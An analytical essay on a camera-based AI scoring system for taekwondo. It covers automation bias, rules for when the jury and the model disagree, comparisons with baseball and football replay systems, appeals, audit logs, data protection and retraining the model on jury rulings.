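The safest order is for officials to watch the replay and record a provisional ruling before they see the model's suggestion, because another opinion could influence theirs. *Is the Quality of Judging in Women Artistic Gymnastics Equivalent* reports that gymnastics judges adjusted their scores when they knew what other judges had given, and that the sport's 2009 rules stopped them from seeing those scores. *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* also lists conformity to other judges' scores among the known biases in sport.

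A review could then work like this:

1. The jury sees the selected clips from several angles, at normal speed and in slow motion, without graphics.
2. It records "yes", "no" or "can't tell".
3. The software shows its suggestion.
4. If the two agree, the ruling stands. If they disagree, or the jury couldn't tell, the jury opens the measurements and overlays and watches the relevant frames again.

This procedure shouldn't take much longer than an ordinary review. The model and the jury disagreed on about 5% of the Paris clips. At that rate, about 13 of the 255 reviews at the Games would have needed a second look because of a disagreement. Officials lose most of the time they would save by simply confirming suggestions, but they still save the time it takes to find the frames.

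Having referees rule before they see the AI's output doesn't entirely remove automation bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents assessed mammograms and then saw the AI's output. Some changed their assessment because the AI's output showed them something they had missed, others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

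A taekwondo jury that changes its ruling after seeing the system's suggestion should select the video frame that changed its mind. If it can't find one, it should keep its first ruling. The federation can compare juries' first and final rulings with those of independent referees. Suppose that in 1,000 reviews the suggestions lead juries to correct 25 mistakes and to change ten correct rulings to wrong ones. The system has then reduced the number of mistakes by 15, and the federation can use the ten new errors to find where the display needs work.

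The model's confidence should also stay hidden until the official has made a provisional ruling. FST.ai's colour coding is quick to read, but officials could easily treat green as permission to stop checking. A sentence such as "in testing, 9 of 10 suggestions like this were correct" is slower to read but makes the possibility of error clearer. None of these studies compares the two formats, so the referee experiment should test both. If the federation hasn't checked the model's calibration, it is better not to show confidence.

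Written reasons deserve the same caution. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, assured language could worsen automation bias, although the studies it reviewed hadn't tested this directly. Officials mostly don't need a written reason for contact and turns, because they have the frames and measurements. Text can help with a disputed grab or a fencing priority call by naming the rule, as long as officials read it after ruling.

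When the model abstains, the display should show what is missing without hinting at a verdict. For example, the jury can respond to "Camera 2: foot hidden at the moment of contact" by trying another camera, whereas "Contact: 58%, uncertain" encourages them to rule that there was contact.

FST.ai gives "impact lower bound 62.1 below threshold 65" as an example of a message for a kick sent to review. The message is accurate, but it reads like a rejection, even though more than half of the measured range lies above 65. Showing the whole range beside the threshold would be fairer to the kicker.

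Abstention also changes the mix of cases that officials see. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that when AI sorts scans by risk, radiologists who know they are looking at a high-risk group may unconsciously change how readily they report cancer. Similarly, a jury that receives only the kicks on which the software abstained might become more or less willing to award points. A federation could check for this by mixing clear kicks into training sessions and comparing the jury's rulings on the same clips with and without them.

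## Who decides when the model and the official disagree

A jury may still disagree with the software after watching the replay, so the federation needs a rule for which verdict goes on the scoreboard. The rule also has to cover cases where the jury does nothing, runs out of time or can't agree. The possible rules differ most in these cases.

### One kick under five rules

In Shariatmadar and Osman's example, FST.ai suggests five points for a turning head kick with 88% confidence, but the jurors reject the suggestion because they see too little contact.

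The table shows what the kicker would get under five rules. It assumes that the kick hadn't scored before the review and that the jury has two members who must agree before they can confirm or override anything.

| Rule | Both jurors reject the kick in time | Nobody rules before time runs out | The jurors disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official must confirm every suggestion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
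| The suggestion stands unless officials override it | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The model decides factual calls and officials decide the rest | 5 if enough contact is a factual question, otherwise 0 | Same | Same |
| A disagreement goes to a second official | The second official decides | Needs a further rule | The second official decides |
| The model has one vote beside the two jurors | 0 | 5 if a single vote is enough, 0 if it takes two | 5 |

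The first two rules give the same result if the jury acts in time. If it doesn't, the resulting scores differ by five points, which could easily decide a round.

### Two defaults behind the same promise

Both FST.ai papers promise that people will have the last word. In the first, Shariatmadar and Osman leave the final decision to the jury and define it like this:

- final decision = the AI's decision, if the jury accepts it
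- final decision = the jury's decision, if the jury overrides the AI

This doesn't cover a jury that does neither. But in the described workflow, points reach the scoreboard only after a juror confirms them, so no points are added if the jury doesn't respond. Jurors can also flag a kick for further review, which helps only if someone else is available to rule on it.

In the second paper, Shariatmadar and colleagues describe an "optional jury override", a switch with two positions:

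- O = 0: final decision = the AI's decision
- O = 1: final decision = the human decision

The switch stays at 0 unless somebody overrides the AI, so the kicker now gets five points if the jury does nothing. Shariatmadar and colleagues write that this keeps referees and jurors as the final decision-makers. That is true in the sense that any jury that acts in time can overrule the model, but the model's verdict becomes official when nobody acts.

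The two papers differ less than these definitions suggest. The first paper's roadmap ends, if regulators approve, with a fully automated phase in which human override is optional. In the second paper, a diagram caption puts human confirmation after the optional override, which would restore the first default. An organiser therefore can't rely on phrases like "human in the loop" and should ask the developers what the scoreboard will show if nobody touches the screen.

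When the jury doesn't rule on a score the software suggests, awarding the points can lead to fewer mistakes than withholding them. Suppose the software makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 950 are right. The jury fails to rule on 100 of them, 95 right and five wrong, and is always right about the rest. Requiring officials to confirm every suggestion would lose 95 good scores, while letting suggestions stand by default would award only five bad ones. Letting them stand leads to fewer mistakes as long as more than half of the suggestions that nobody ruled on are right.

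However, juries would mostly run out of time on difficult kicks, and the model is probably less accurate on those too. The default also affects how often people check. If the match can't resume until somebody rules, everyone notices when the jury hasn't, but if the override is optional, a jury that isn't paying attention looks the same as one that agrees. If the jury stopped checking altogether, all 50 bad scores would stand.

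Even when jurors must confirm the model's rulings, automation bias can lead them to confirm everything. This is another reason for them to record their own ruling first.

### Facts, second opinions and votes

The kick in the example shows how hard it is to separate factual calls, which the model would decide, from the rest. If the rules require only that the foot touch the headgear, the question is factual, and the model's five points stand despite the jury's objection. If the rules require a certain level of impact, the answer depends on force, which a camera doesn't measure, so the jury's view should prevail. Whoever decides which calls count as factual therefore decides many disputes in advance.

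This rule also needs a fallback for factual calls on which the model abstains. Otherwise nobody has the authority to make them.

Sending disagreements to a second official would take little time overall. At the Paris rate of disagreement, a court with 40 matches a day would need one about three times a day. But Shariatmadar and Osman expect FST.ai to reduce the need for large review teams, and a federation that cuts its team to save money may have no second official available.

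The second official should watch the footage before learning which verdict came from the model and which from the jury. If this official can't tell which verdict is right, the original call should stand. This review won't catch mistakes that the model and the jury share, because it happens only when they disagree.

Giving the model a vote seems modest, but it makes the model the tie-breaker. Suppose each of two jurors is right on 80% of contested kicks, the model is right on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both jurors are right 64% of the time. They split 32% of the time, and the model then decides. The panel as a whole is right on

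0.64 + 0.32 × 0.90 = 92.8%

of the kicks, which is better than the model alone. If each juror is right on only 70%, the result is 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.90 = 86.8%, which is worse than the model alone. In both cases, the model's single vote settles at least 32% of the kicks. The jurors in the example both saw too little contact, so they would outvote it.

The number of voters matters too. If one official and one model each have one vote, every disagreement is a tie. Boxing would have a similar problem if it added a model to its three judges, because the panel could then split two against two.

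In a New Year's resolution for boxing in 2026, DAZN News went further and proposed an AI "fourth judge" that would score the whole fight. The loser's corner could challenge the decision, and the AI would then uphold or overturn it. If two judges picked boxer A while the third judge and the AI picked boxer B, counting all four votes equally would produce a draw. Under the proposal, B would win after a challenge, so the "fourth judge" would act as a court of appeal. DAZN News accepts that split decisions, majority decisions and draws need more work. A draw, for example, has no losing corner to make the challenge.

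### Who may change a taekwondo score today

Taekwondo already divides authority between machines and several officials. The table combines the existing procedures with World Taekwondo's June 2026 amendments.

| Who or what | Power over the score |
|---|---|
| Trunk sensors | Decide whether a kick to the trunk was hard enough |
| Judge | Confirms punches and adds points for a turn |
| Centre referee | Gives penalties and cancels points scored with a prohibited act |
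| Review jury | Accepts or rejects a replay request |
| Technical delegate or supervisory board | May rule on an unclear passive foul in the last ten seconds at top-grade events, if the jury asks |

The delegate or the board can also review a decision at any time if the referee stopped the contest or an injury affected the result. Similarly, at Taekwondo Canada, if a doctor decides that an athlete who may have faked an injury can't continue, the delegate, the board or the referee chair makes the replay decision.

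The review jury's ruling is still final, except for a narrow right of appeal over scoring arithmetic. Coaches can use the technical card to point out that the referee forgot to cancel points after a penalty, or that the operator entered the wrong score. Such challenges correct mistakes in running the match without reopening the jury's judgement about what the video shows.

Electronic scoring in taekwondo has gained authority this year without any AI. Under the old version of World Taekwondo's *WT Competition Rules and Interpretations*, the electronic system decided technique, impact and contact for everything except punches, and replay could change its rulings only on head kicks. Since January 2026, coaches can't request that replay in bouts with head sensors, so the jury in the example would normally rule on contact only if the athletes wore conventional headgear.

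The June amendments don't give a camera-based model any role, so its suggestion could only be advice to the jury. If a federation adopted FST.ai's optional override, it would need to rewrite the clause that makes "the decision of the Review Jury" final. Otherwise, a suggestion could count as the jury's decision because nobody had overridden it, and the coach couldn't appeal a verdict that no official had reached. Only rulings made by an official should be final.

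### What happens in baseball, football and tennis

In Major League Baseball, a machine has the final say on balls and strikes, but only when a player challenges the umpire's call. Under the Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge System, the umpire calls every pitch, and the batter, pitcher or catcher has about two seconds to challenge. The system then compares the tracked pitch with the strike zone. NBC Sports explains that the result is binding, even if it contradicts the umpire.

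According to the league's guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), if the system hasn't tracked the pitch, the umpire's call stands and the team keeps its challenge. In the 2025 spring training trial, the system failed to track four of 88,534 pitches. Players challenged 2.6% of the called pitches and won 52.2% of those challenges, which took 13.8 seconds on average.

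Football gives the original call much more protection. Under the *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* from IFAB, the body that writes football's laws, the referee must always make a decision first. Referees can't leave a difficult call to the video assistant, because this would lead to indecisive refereeing, too many reviews and serious trouble if the technology failed. The original call changes only if the video shows a "clear and obvious error". The video assistant can recommend a review, but only the referee can start one, and the referee makes the final decision.

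Football also separates facts from judgement, but it doesn't let a machine decide the facts. The referee can usually rely on the video assistant's report for a factual question, such as whether a foul was inside the penalty area, but should normally go to the monitor to judge the intensity of a challenge. The 2026/27 laws published by the FA, English football's governing body, let competitions use technology to help referees make or change decisions about offside and whether the ball was out of play, but the referee's decisions on the facts of play remain final.

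A challenge under baseball's rule would give the taekwondo kicker five points, whatever the jury thought. But the kicker would probably get nothing under football's rule, because a jury that sees too little contact would be unlikely to call the original ruling a clear and obvious error.

Many professional tennis tournaments have gone further than either sport and replaced line judges with electronic line calling. The system makes both the initial and the final call, so if it misses a ball, there is no line judge's call to fall back on.

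Taekwondo could follow baseball and football by letting the original ruling stand if time runs out, the cameras fail or the officials can't agree. The fallback would then not depend on what the model suggested.

### Why officials should have the last word

Officials know things about a bout that a contact model may not take into account, such as whether a kick landed after the referee's command to break or whether the kicker was holding the opponent. A model could correctly detect that a foot hit the headgear and still suggest points that the rules don't allow.

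Developers could add these conditions to the software and give it the referee's commands and penalties as inputs. This would cover the exceptions people have anticipated, but an official can also deal with unforeseen ones, such as a kick that lands while the opponent is adjusting loose headgear.

Safety is another reason to keep people in charge. A referee who sees an athlete stagger has to stop the match at once, whatever result the software gives for the kick. Taekwondo Canada's guidance also puts the athlete's health before the score. After a count of ten, the referee must wait for the doctor's decision before asking for a replay to check whether the athlete was pretending.

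But the power to stop a match is separate from the power to award points. A federation could let a machine decide whether a foot touched the headgear and still leave every decision about injuries to the referee and the doctor. Safety is therefore a very good reason to have a referee, but it doesn't justify letting the referee overrule a measurement.

Legitimacy is harder to assess, because athletes and spectators don't all want the same thing. In a May 2023 survey of players and coaches in Triple-A, the top level of baseball's minor leagues, 60% preferred the challenge system, 24% preferred umpires alone, and 16% wanted the machine to call every pitch. *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* attributes the preference mainly to a desire to keep a human element. Full automation also led to more walks, which slowed the games, and would have removed the value of pitch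 framing, a catcher's skill at making a pitch look like a strike.

Fans surveyed during spring training in 2025 seem to have felt differently. When asked how the sport should proceed, 69% chose full automation and 31% chose human umpires. The challenge system doesn't seem to have been an option, so the two surveys aren't directly comparable. Still, a taekwondo federation shouldn't assume that people will always find a human ruling more legitimate. It could ask its athletes which system they find more legitimate, ideally after they have lost a point under each.

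One argument for giving officials the final say is that they can explain a ruling, get more training or lose an appointment, while a model can't be held responsible. Supporters of the model can reply that the people who built, tested and approved it can be. Holding them responsible may also be fairer than blaming a juror who had three seconds to reject a suggestion, because officials who have formal authority but no realistic chance to use it mainly serve to take the blame.

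### Why a machine should decide some facts

One argument for giving the machine the final say is that officials sometimes can't see what happened. If a well-tested system measures something better than they do, letting them overrule it will add mistakes. The system would also apply the same threshold on every court, whereas two juries may disagree about how much contact is enough.

But consistency is valuable only if the threshold is sensible, and baseball needed human judgement to set it, even with precise measurement. The rulebook defines the strike zone as a three-dimensional box. The league tested a three-dimensional version, but breaking balls that just nicked the edges made the strike calls inconsistent. With a flat zone at the front of the plate, some slow curveballs counted as strikes even though they landed in the dirt. The league finally moved the flat zone to the middle of the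 plate, where the results matched how people traditionally called strikes.

A consistent mistake can also be worse than a random one. If a camera angle makes near misses look like contact, the software will make the same mistake all day, and athletes who attack from that side will benefit.

Machines are clearly faster. Machine reviews in baseball take 13.8 seconds on average, while the quickest taekwondo review in Paris took 47 seconds, although tracking a ball is easier than judging a kick. IFAB sets no time limit on reviews because it considers accuracy more important than speed.

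A stronger argument is that crowds can't intimidate software and coaches can't sway it with favours. Shariatmadar and colleagues report that referees they interviewed saw less emotional bias and less pressure from the panel as benefits of FST.ai. A biased judge can also affect a match without leaving any proof, because many close calls are defensible either way.

But the people who run the system can be corrupt too. Someone who changes a threshold or moves a camera could help an athlete without speaking to a referee. In baseball, the strike zone depends on the player's height, so independent testers measure the players and a research institute checks the results to prevent manipulation. The league also delays its data on pitch locations so that teams can't use it to decide when to challenge.

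A good reply from defenders of machine authority is that a federation can lock the model's settings before a tournament and have an outsider check them, but it can't inspect a judge's motives in the same way.

The software would also have to stay independent of the officials. FST.ai 2.0 includes an agent that learns when to flag a decision, make a suggestion or request an override. If a referee's decisions differ a lot from the AI's, the agent intervenes more cautiously or leaves the matter to the jury. Shariatmadar and colleagues report that the agent raised agreement by 6.4% in 1,500 simulated matches. But higher agreement doesn't mean better rulings. If the referee is biased, the agent could become more cautious when athletes need it to flag the referee's decisions.

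The case for letting a model decide is strongest for calls that need a simple measurement, such as whether a foot crossed the boundary line. The line doesn't move, organisers can point cameras along it, and no one has to judge how much force is enough. A federation could let a model make these calls if the model makes fewer mistakes than juries in independent tests. The case is much weaker for head contact, because nobody knows which side was right in most of the Paris disagreements.

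### What officials need to overrule a model

Officials have real authority only if they have enough time to use it. Half a second of video takes two seconds to watch at quarter speed, and eight seconds to watch from four cameras, not counting any time the juror spends pausing on a frame or talking to a colleague. The three-second confirmation that Shariatmadar and Osman describe therefore leaves time for only one angle at that speed.

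A tournament with dozens of matches a day may need a time limit on reviews. But if the model's suggestion takes effect when time runs out, a fighter could gain points just because the replay screen was slow. Letting the official's original ruling stand avoids this.

Officials also need evidence that doesn't come from the model. To protect privacy, Shariatmadar and Osman propose showing the jury less raw video and using anonymised overlays such as skeletons and highlighted impact zones. This would make the software very hard to overrule. The jurors in the 88% example rejected the score after watching the video. If they had seen only a skeleton drawn from the model's own joint positions, a misplaced ankle would have looked like contact to them too.

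The privacy benefit is also small when the bout is already on television. It may matter more at a local children's event, but the organiser could restrict who sees the footage and delete it later. IFAB gives video assistants independent access to the broadcast footage and control of the replay, and the referee can ask for more angles and speeds. A taekwondo jury needs the same access to footage and control over how it is replayed.

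Training should cover how the system fails as well as how to operate it. Football requires special qualifications for video assistants and replay operators. If one of them can't continue and no qualified replacement is available, the match normally goes on without video assistance. A taekwondo organiser could adopt a similar rule and go back to ordinary replay when no trained operator is present.

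Officials must be able to override the model without damaging their careers. The FST.ai 2.0 dashboard calculates how often referees agree with the AI and measures a referee's improvement by the change in this rate. In the developers' example, referees agree with the AI on 26 of 30 contested events, or 86.7%.

Judging referees by how often they agree with the AI gives them an incentive to copy it, even when it is wrong. If the AI was wrong in all four disagreements, a referee who got every call right would have an agreement rate of 86.7%, while one who copied the AI would have 100% despite making four wrong rulings. The developers also want to track reaction times and suggest that referees' profiles could support certification, so referees who check the AI carefully might be marked down both for disagreeing with it and for taking longer.

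A federation should compare referees' decisions with rulings from an independent panel, and count a correct override as a success. It should also look into referees who never override the model. If the model is wrong on one call in 20, a referee who has agreed with it 200 times in a row has probably approved about ten mistakes.

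## Records, appeals and responsibility after a disputed result

An official who accepts or overrides a model's suggestion may have to defend the ruling weeks later, and whoever reviews it will depend on the records the organiser kept.

### What to save for each call

Shariatmadar and Osman propose that FST.ai keep an encrypted log at the venue. Each entry would contain a timestamped video segment, the model's confidence scores, the pose and motion data, the jury's response and the final score. This log is a good start, but it often would not be enough to find out why a call went wrong.

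| What to save | In the proposed log? | What an examiner could check |
|---|---|---|
| Original footage from every camera, with sound | One video segment | Whether another angle shows a gap or a raised arm |
| Raw readings from the scoring sensors (PSS) | Not listed | Whether the sensors registered a hit at that moment |
| Joint positions and movement | Yes | Whether the software misplaced an ankle |
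| Model version and all thresholds | Not listed | Whether the organiser ran the system it had tested |
| The model's output, including abstentions | Confidence scores | What the model suggested, if anything |
| What the official saw, and in what order | Not listed | Whether the official ruled before seeing the suggestion |
| The ruling and the reason for it | Ruling only | Whether the official doubted the contact, the turn or something else |

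FST.ai 2.0 would also store the overlays, according to Shariatmadar and colleagues, which would preserve part of what the officials saw.

Thresholds are easy to forget. Suppose a weight category requires an impact of 70, but the operator has left the setting at 65 from the previous category. A kick with an impact of 67 then scores when it shouldn't. The video, joint positions and model's confidence could all look normal, so only the saved threshold would show the mistake.

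An examiner who has the same model version and settings can run the software again on the same footage. If the software uses dropout, its answer may change from run to run, so the log should include the output of every original run.

The reason for a ruling is also worth recording. In Shariatmadar and Osman's example, the jurors reject a turning head kick because of insufficient contact, but the system stores only "Rejected" as feedback. A juror could instead tap "no contact", "too little force", "no turn" or "after the break", which would take about a second.

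In the published workflow, the software writes the log when it registers a score, so a kick it missed altogether may leave no entry. Recording whole matches is the safest solution. Two cameras recording at 50 megabits per second produce about 45 GB an hour, or 360 GB in an eight-hour day, which fits on an ordinary disk.

It is unclear whether FST.ai would keep any footage. Shariatmadar and Osman include video in the log, but they say in their privacy section that the system won't archive footage and will retain only data such as joint paths, classifications and confidence scores. Without the video, an examiner couldn't tell whether the system had recorded an ankle in the wrong position.

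Encryption stops outsiders from reading the log, but it doesn't show whether somebody with the key has changed an entry. A chain of hashes can. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single number in the file produces a completely different code. The software calculates each new code from the current entry and the previous code:

codeₙ = H(entryₙ, codeₙ₋₁)

If someone edits an entry in the records, the codes from that entry on no longer match. The operator could hide the edit by recalculating those codes, so the organiser should send the latest code to an outside body after every match.

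### How California handles petitions

Boxing and mixed martial arts in the United States already have a public procedure for disputed results. In California, an athlete normally has five days to petition the state's athletic commission. The petition form lists three grounds: collusion, an error in compiling the scorecards that gave the win to the wrong boxer, and a rule violation that affected the result. The form does not list bad judgement alone, and an athlete who alleges a rule violation has to name the rule and explain how the violation changed the outcome.

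The California State Athletic Commission (2026) had four petitions on its agenda for 13 July. Its executive officer recommended upholding three results and changing one.

The recommended change concerned a bare-knuckle bout between Cody Kerr and Iman Williams. Kerr went down after a jab, held his nose and signalled that he wanted to stop, and the referee ruled it a knockout. Slow-motion video from a second angle later showed Williams's finger touching Kerr's eye. The referee said the original ruling was right given the information available, but supported changing the result to a no-contest if the eye injury had ended the fight.

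Another dispute was about timing. Phumi Nkuta was in a choke hold when the final bell rang, and the officials concluded from the replay that he was already unconscious. His lawyer replied that Nkuta had heard the bell, that the opponent held the choke for more than two seconds after it, and that the replay's sound was too poor to settle the matter. An electronic signal from the bell, recorded on the same clock as the video, would have shown when the bell rang, but officials would still have had to judge when Nkuta lost consciousness.

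In the third case, Kevin Mosquera's team argued that his opponent's fall was a knockdown, not a slip, which would have turned a draw into a win. The video didn't clearly show the boxers' feet. The executive officer recommended keeping the draw because a petitioner's video must clearly prove that the call was wrong.

In the remaining case, Danny Martinez complained of fence grabbing and blows to the back of the head. A commission official denied the petition on 8 May after reviewing the video and talking to the officials, and Martinez's side appealed. The referee's written statement is dated 15 May, a week after the denial. A reason recorded during the bout would be better evidence, because whoever recorded it would not yet know what the complaint was.

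The commissioners don't have to follow these recommendations. In early September, the California State Athletic Commission's *Meetings* page still listed a webcast of the July hearing but no minutes, so the recommendations shouldn't be cited as outcomes.

In 2025, Emanuel Navarrete beat Charly Suarez on the scorecards after a cut ended their title fight early. Yardbarker's *CSAC Rules Emanuel Navarrete vs Charly Suarez A 'No-Contest'* reported that the referee blamed the cut on a headbutt. The cause mattered because an accidental headbutt can send a bout to the scorecards, whereas a cut from a legal punch can give the boxer who threw it a technical knockout. Rafael's *California commission changes result of Navarrete-Suarez to no contest* reported that the California commission voted unanimously to change the result to a no-contest and that the sanctioning body ordered an immediate rematch.

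Commissions are more reluctant to revisit a referee's judgement. MMA Payout's *Aspen Ladd loses CSAC appeal as TKO upheld* (2019) reports that California denied an appeal over an allegedly premature stoppage. New Jersey looked for a "self-evident and palpable error", according to theScore's *NJ commission rejects Dvalishvili's appeal of controversial loss to Simon*. Hawaii went further and ruled that a referee's stoppage "shall not be reviewed", as reported in Sherdog's *Hawaii Commission Denies Juliana Velasquez's Appeal of Loss at Bellator 278*.

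### The field-of-play doctrine

Disputes in Olympic sports can reach the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). Under its field-of-play doctrine, arbitrators normally let an official's ruling stand, even if it may have been wrong, unless there was bad faith, corruption or arbitrariness. They reason that officials are trained and saw the action, and that sport needs results to be final.

CAS applied this approach to boxing at the 1996 Olympics, after a referee disqualified the French boxer Christophe Mendy for a low blow. The arbitrators declined to review the call because the officials at the ring were better placed to judge it.

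A gymnastics case from the 2004 Olympics is closer to a software error. Judges gave the South Korean gymnast Yang Tae-young's parallel bars routine a start value (the highest score it could earn) of 9.9 instead of 10. Yang finished third, 0.049 points behind the winner, so the missing 0.1 points would have been enough for gold. The sport's federation admitted the mistake.

CAS still refused to change the result. The Korean team hadn't protested in time, and nobody could know how the gymnasts would have performed on the last apparatus with the correct scores. The arbitrators accepted that changing the result wouldn't mean second-guessing a judgement, because everyone agreed that the number was wrong, but they thought it better to leave the result alone.

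### Would a faulty model count as an official's mistake?

No CAS award seems to have settled how to treat an error by an AI referee. The answer probably depends on what went wrong and whether an official made the ruling.

| What went wrong | Closest existing category |
|---|---|
| An official watched the replay and accepted a bad suggestion | An official's judgement |
| A bad suggestion took effect because nobody ruled | Unclear, since no official exercised any judgement |
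| The threshold differed from the published one | An equipment or rule error |
| The organiser ran a version that the federation hadn't approved | An equipment or rule error |
| The approved version misplaced an ankle | Unclear, since the system ran as approved |

Some of the usual reasons for protecting officials' rulings don't apply to a software suggestion that took effect by default. No trained person assessed the action, and arbitrators could rerun the software under the same conditions, which they can't do with a referee. However, the need for finality applies just as much to software.

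A wrong threshold would be the easiest error to prove, but Yang's case suggests that proof may not be enough. The Korean team could have seen the wrong start value during the competition, whereas a taekwondo coach cannot know that a threshold is wrong unless the organiser displays it. A coach who used the technical card on suspicion alone would risk a penalty point.

A federation can solve much of this in its own rules, because the doctrine limits what outside arbitrators will do but still lets a sport correct its own errors. The rules could classify a wrong setting or an unapproved version as an equipment error, and require the settings to be displayed before each match. If officials discover a wrong threshold before the next round, they could recalculate the affected scores from the saved sensor readings.

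Results are harder to correct later. Boxing officials can declare a no-contest and arrange a rematch, but a taekwondo athlete who wrongly lost a quarter-final can't easily rejoin a tournament after the final. A recalculated score only shows what the scoreboard should have displayed, and the athletes might have fought differently if they had seen the correct score.

### Data protection and the EU AI Act

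The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identifiable person. This includes skeleton data showing an athlete's movements if the organiser can link it to the athlete, even if the file contains a code instead of a name, as FST.ai's sample record does. The regulation also applies to organisations established in the EU when they process data elsewhere, so holding an event in Fujairah wouldn't necessarily exempt a German university.

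Joint positions used only to recognise kicks shouldn't fall under the stricter rules for biometric data, which apply when the purpose is to identify someone. But FST.ai 2.0 also includes a tool that helps classify Para athletes by measuring things like the range of motion in their hips. These measurements could reveal details of an impairment, which would make them health data, and the organiser would need a specific legal ground for using them.

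Shariatmadar and Osman write that athletes must consent to the system under the competition's rules. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and an athlete who can't compete without agreeing may not have a real choice. A federation may need another legal basis, and should take particular care at cadet events, where the athletes are children.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A point in a club match probably doesn't have such effects, but a ruling that denies an athlete a major title might. Involving an official isn't necessarily enough to avoid the restriction. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. If juries almost always confirm a system's suggestion, that suggestion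 might likewise count as the decision.

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses that it lists as high-risk. Refereeing isn't listed, but systems that evaluate people's performance in work-related relationships are. FST.ai's dashboard, which tracks referees' reaction times and how often they agree with the AI, could therefore be high-risk even if the head-kick detector isn't. That would depend largely on the referees' contracts and on how the federation used the ratings.

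High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, which the organisations using them must normally retain for at least six months. The people who oversee these systems must also be able to understand the risk of automation bias. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so organisers should check the current start date. A taekwondo federation could sensibly adopt both requirements for its scoring software even if the law doesn't require them.

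The GDPR doesn't allow organisers to keep personal data indefinitely, but six months may be too short for a serious dispute. *Senegal Keeps Its Africa Cup Title, Morocco Weighs Appeal* (Diarra, 2026) reports that in December 2026 CAS restored Senegal's win over Morocco in January's Africa Cup of Nations final, and that Morocco could still appeal in Switzerland. An organiser could delete most footage once the appeal deadline has passed and keep footage of the disputed calls until the case is over.

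### Retraining on the jury's rulings

FST.ai's log has a second purpose, which is to improve the model. Shariatmadar and Osman treat every confirmation and override as a training example, and adjust the model to reduce this penalty:

penalty = λ₁ × CE + λ₂ × (p_AI − p_jury)²

Cross-entropy (CE) is larger when the model gave the jury's ruling a low probability. The second term compares the model's confidence with the paper's "true confidence", and the two λs set how much each term counts.

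Suppose the model gives a turning head kick a probability of 88% and "no score" the other 12%. The cross-entropy loss (CE) is −ln(0.88) ≈ 0.13 if the jury confirms the kick and −ln(0.12) ≈ 2.12, about 17 times as much, if the jury rejects it. The model therefore learns most from cases in which it was confident and the jury disagreed. This is useful if the jury was right, but if the jury overlooked a toe on the headgear, it trains the model to overlook such contact too.

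Training the model on suggestions the jury confirmed can be just as harmful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong, and the jury catches 30 of them. The other 20 go into the training data as correct answers, so the model learns to repeat its own mistakes. This happens more often when officials are more prone to automation bias.

Shariatmadar and colleagues also tuned FST.ai 2.0's uncertainty bands to match how confident the referees were as a group. This could widen the bands for calls that people find difficult, but it could also narrow them where most referees make the same mistake.

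Retraining tends to increase the agreement rate whether or not the rulings get better. Overrides still help developers find possible errors. A federation could send all overrides and a random sample of confirmations to independent referees, and train the model only on the calls those referees agree on. It should also keep the model fixed during a tournament so that all athletes compete under the same system.

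### Who checks the developers

Three of the four people who wrote the FST.ai 2.0 paper hold posts in taekwondo, one of them at World Taekwondo. Under the first paper's plan for an international rollout, World Taekwondo would certify the technical standards, so one developer's employer would approve the system.

Developers' posts in the sport could affect survey results, though this doesn't suggest bad faith. For example, referees who hope for international appointments may hesitate to rate a system poorly if a World Taekwondo director helped develop it. An outside body should run such surveys anonymously, and developers with posts in the sport should stay out of decisions to buy or certify their own system.

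Athletic commissions have a similar problem. California's commission licenses referees and also hears petitions about their rulings, so it has some interest in finding that they did well. But its procedure is public, so anyone can read the petitions and the staff's reasons and attend the hearing.

Shariatmadar and Osman mention regular bias audits and an independent ethics committee, but they don't name the committee's members or give the audits' results. An audit that outsiders could trust would need several things:

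- **An independent appointment.** Neither the developers nor the officials who chose the system should select the auditor, and the fee shouldn't depend on the findings.
- **Access to the system.** The auditor needs the exact version used in matches, its settings, the complete logs, and original footage that includes unchallenged calls.
- **A record of changes.** This should show who altered a threshold, moved a camera or installed an update, and when.
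- **The right to publish.** The developers could correct factual errors before publication, but they shouldn't be able to block the report.

The auditor could begin by rerunning a random sample of logged calls and checking that the outputs and settings match the log. If one entry in 100 is faulty, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty entry.

Accuracy needs a separate test with independent referees, and the auditor should compare error rates across groups of athletes. FST.ai 2.0's "Fairness Index" instead measures differences in the pattern of calls. Such differences aren't necessarily unfair, because one weight category may attempt more turning kicks than another. A model could also award both categories the same number of points while missing twice as many good kicks in one as in the other.
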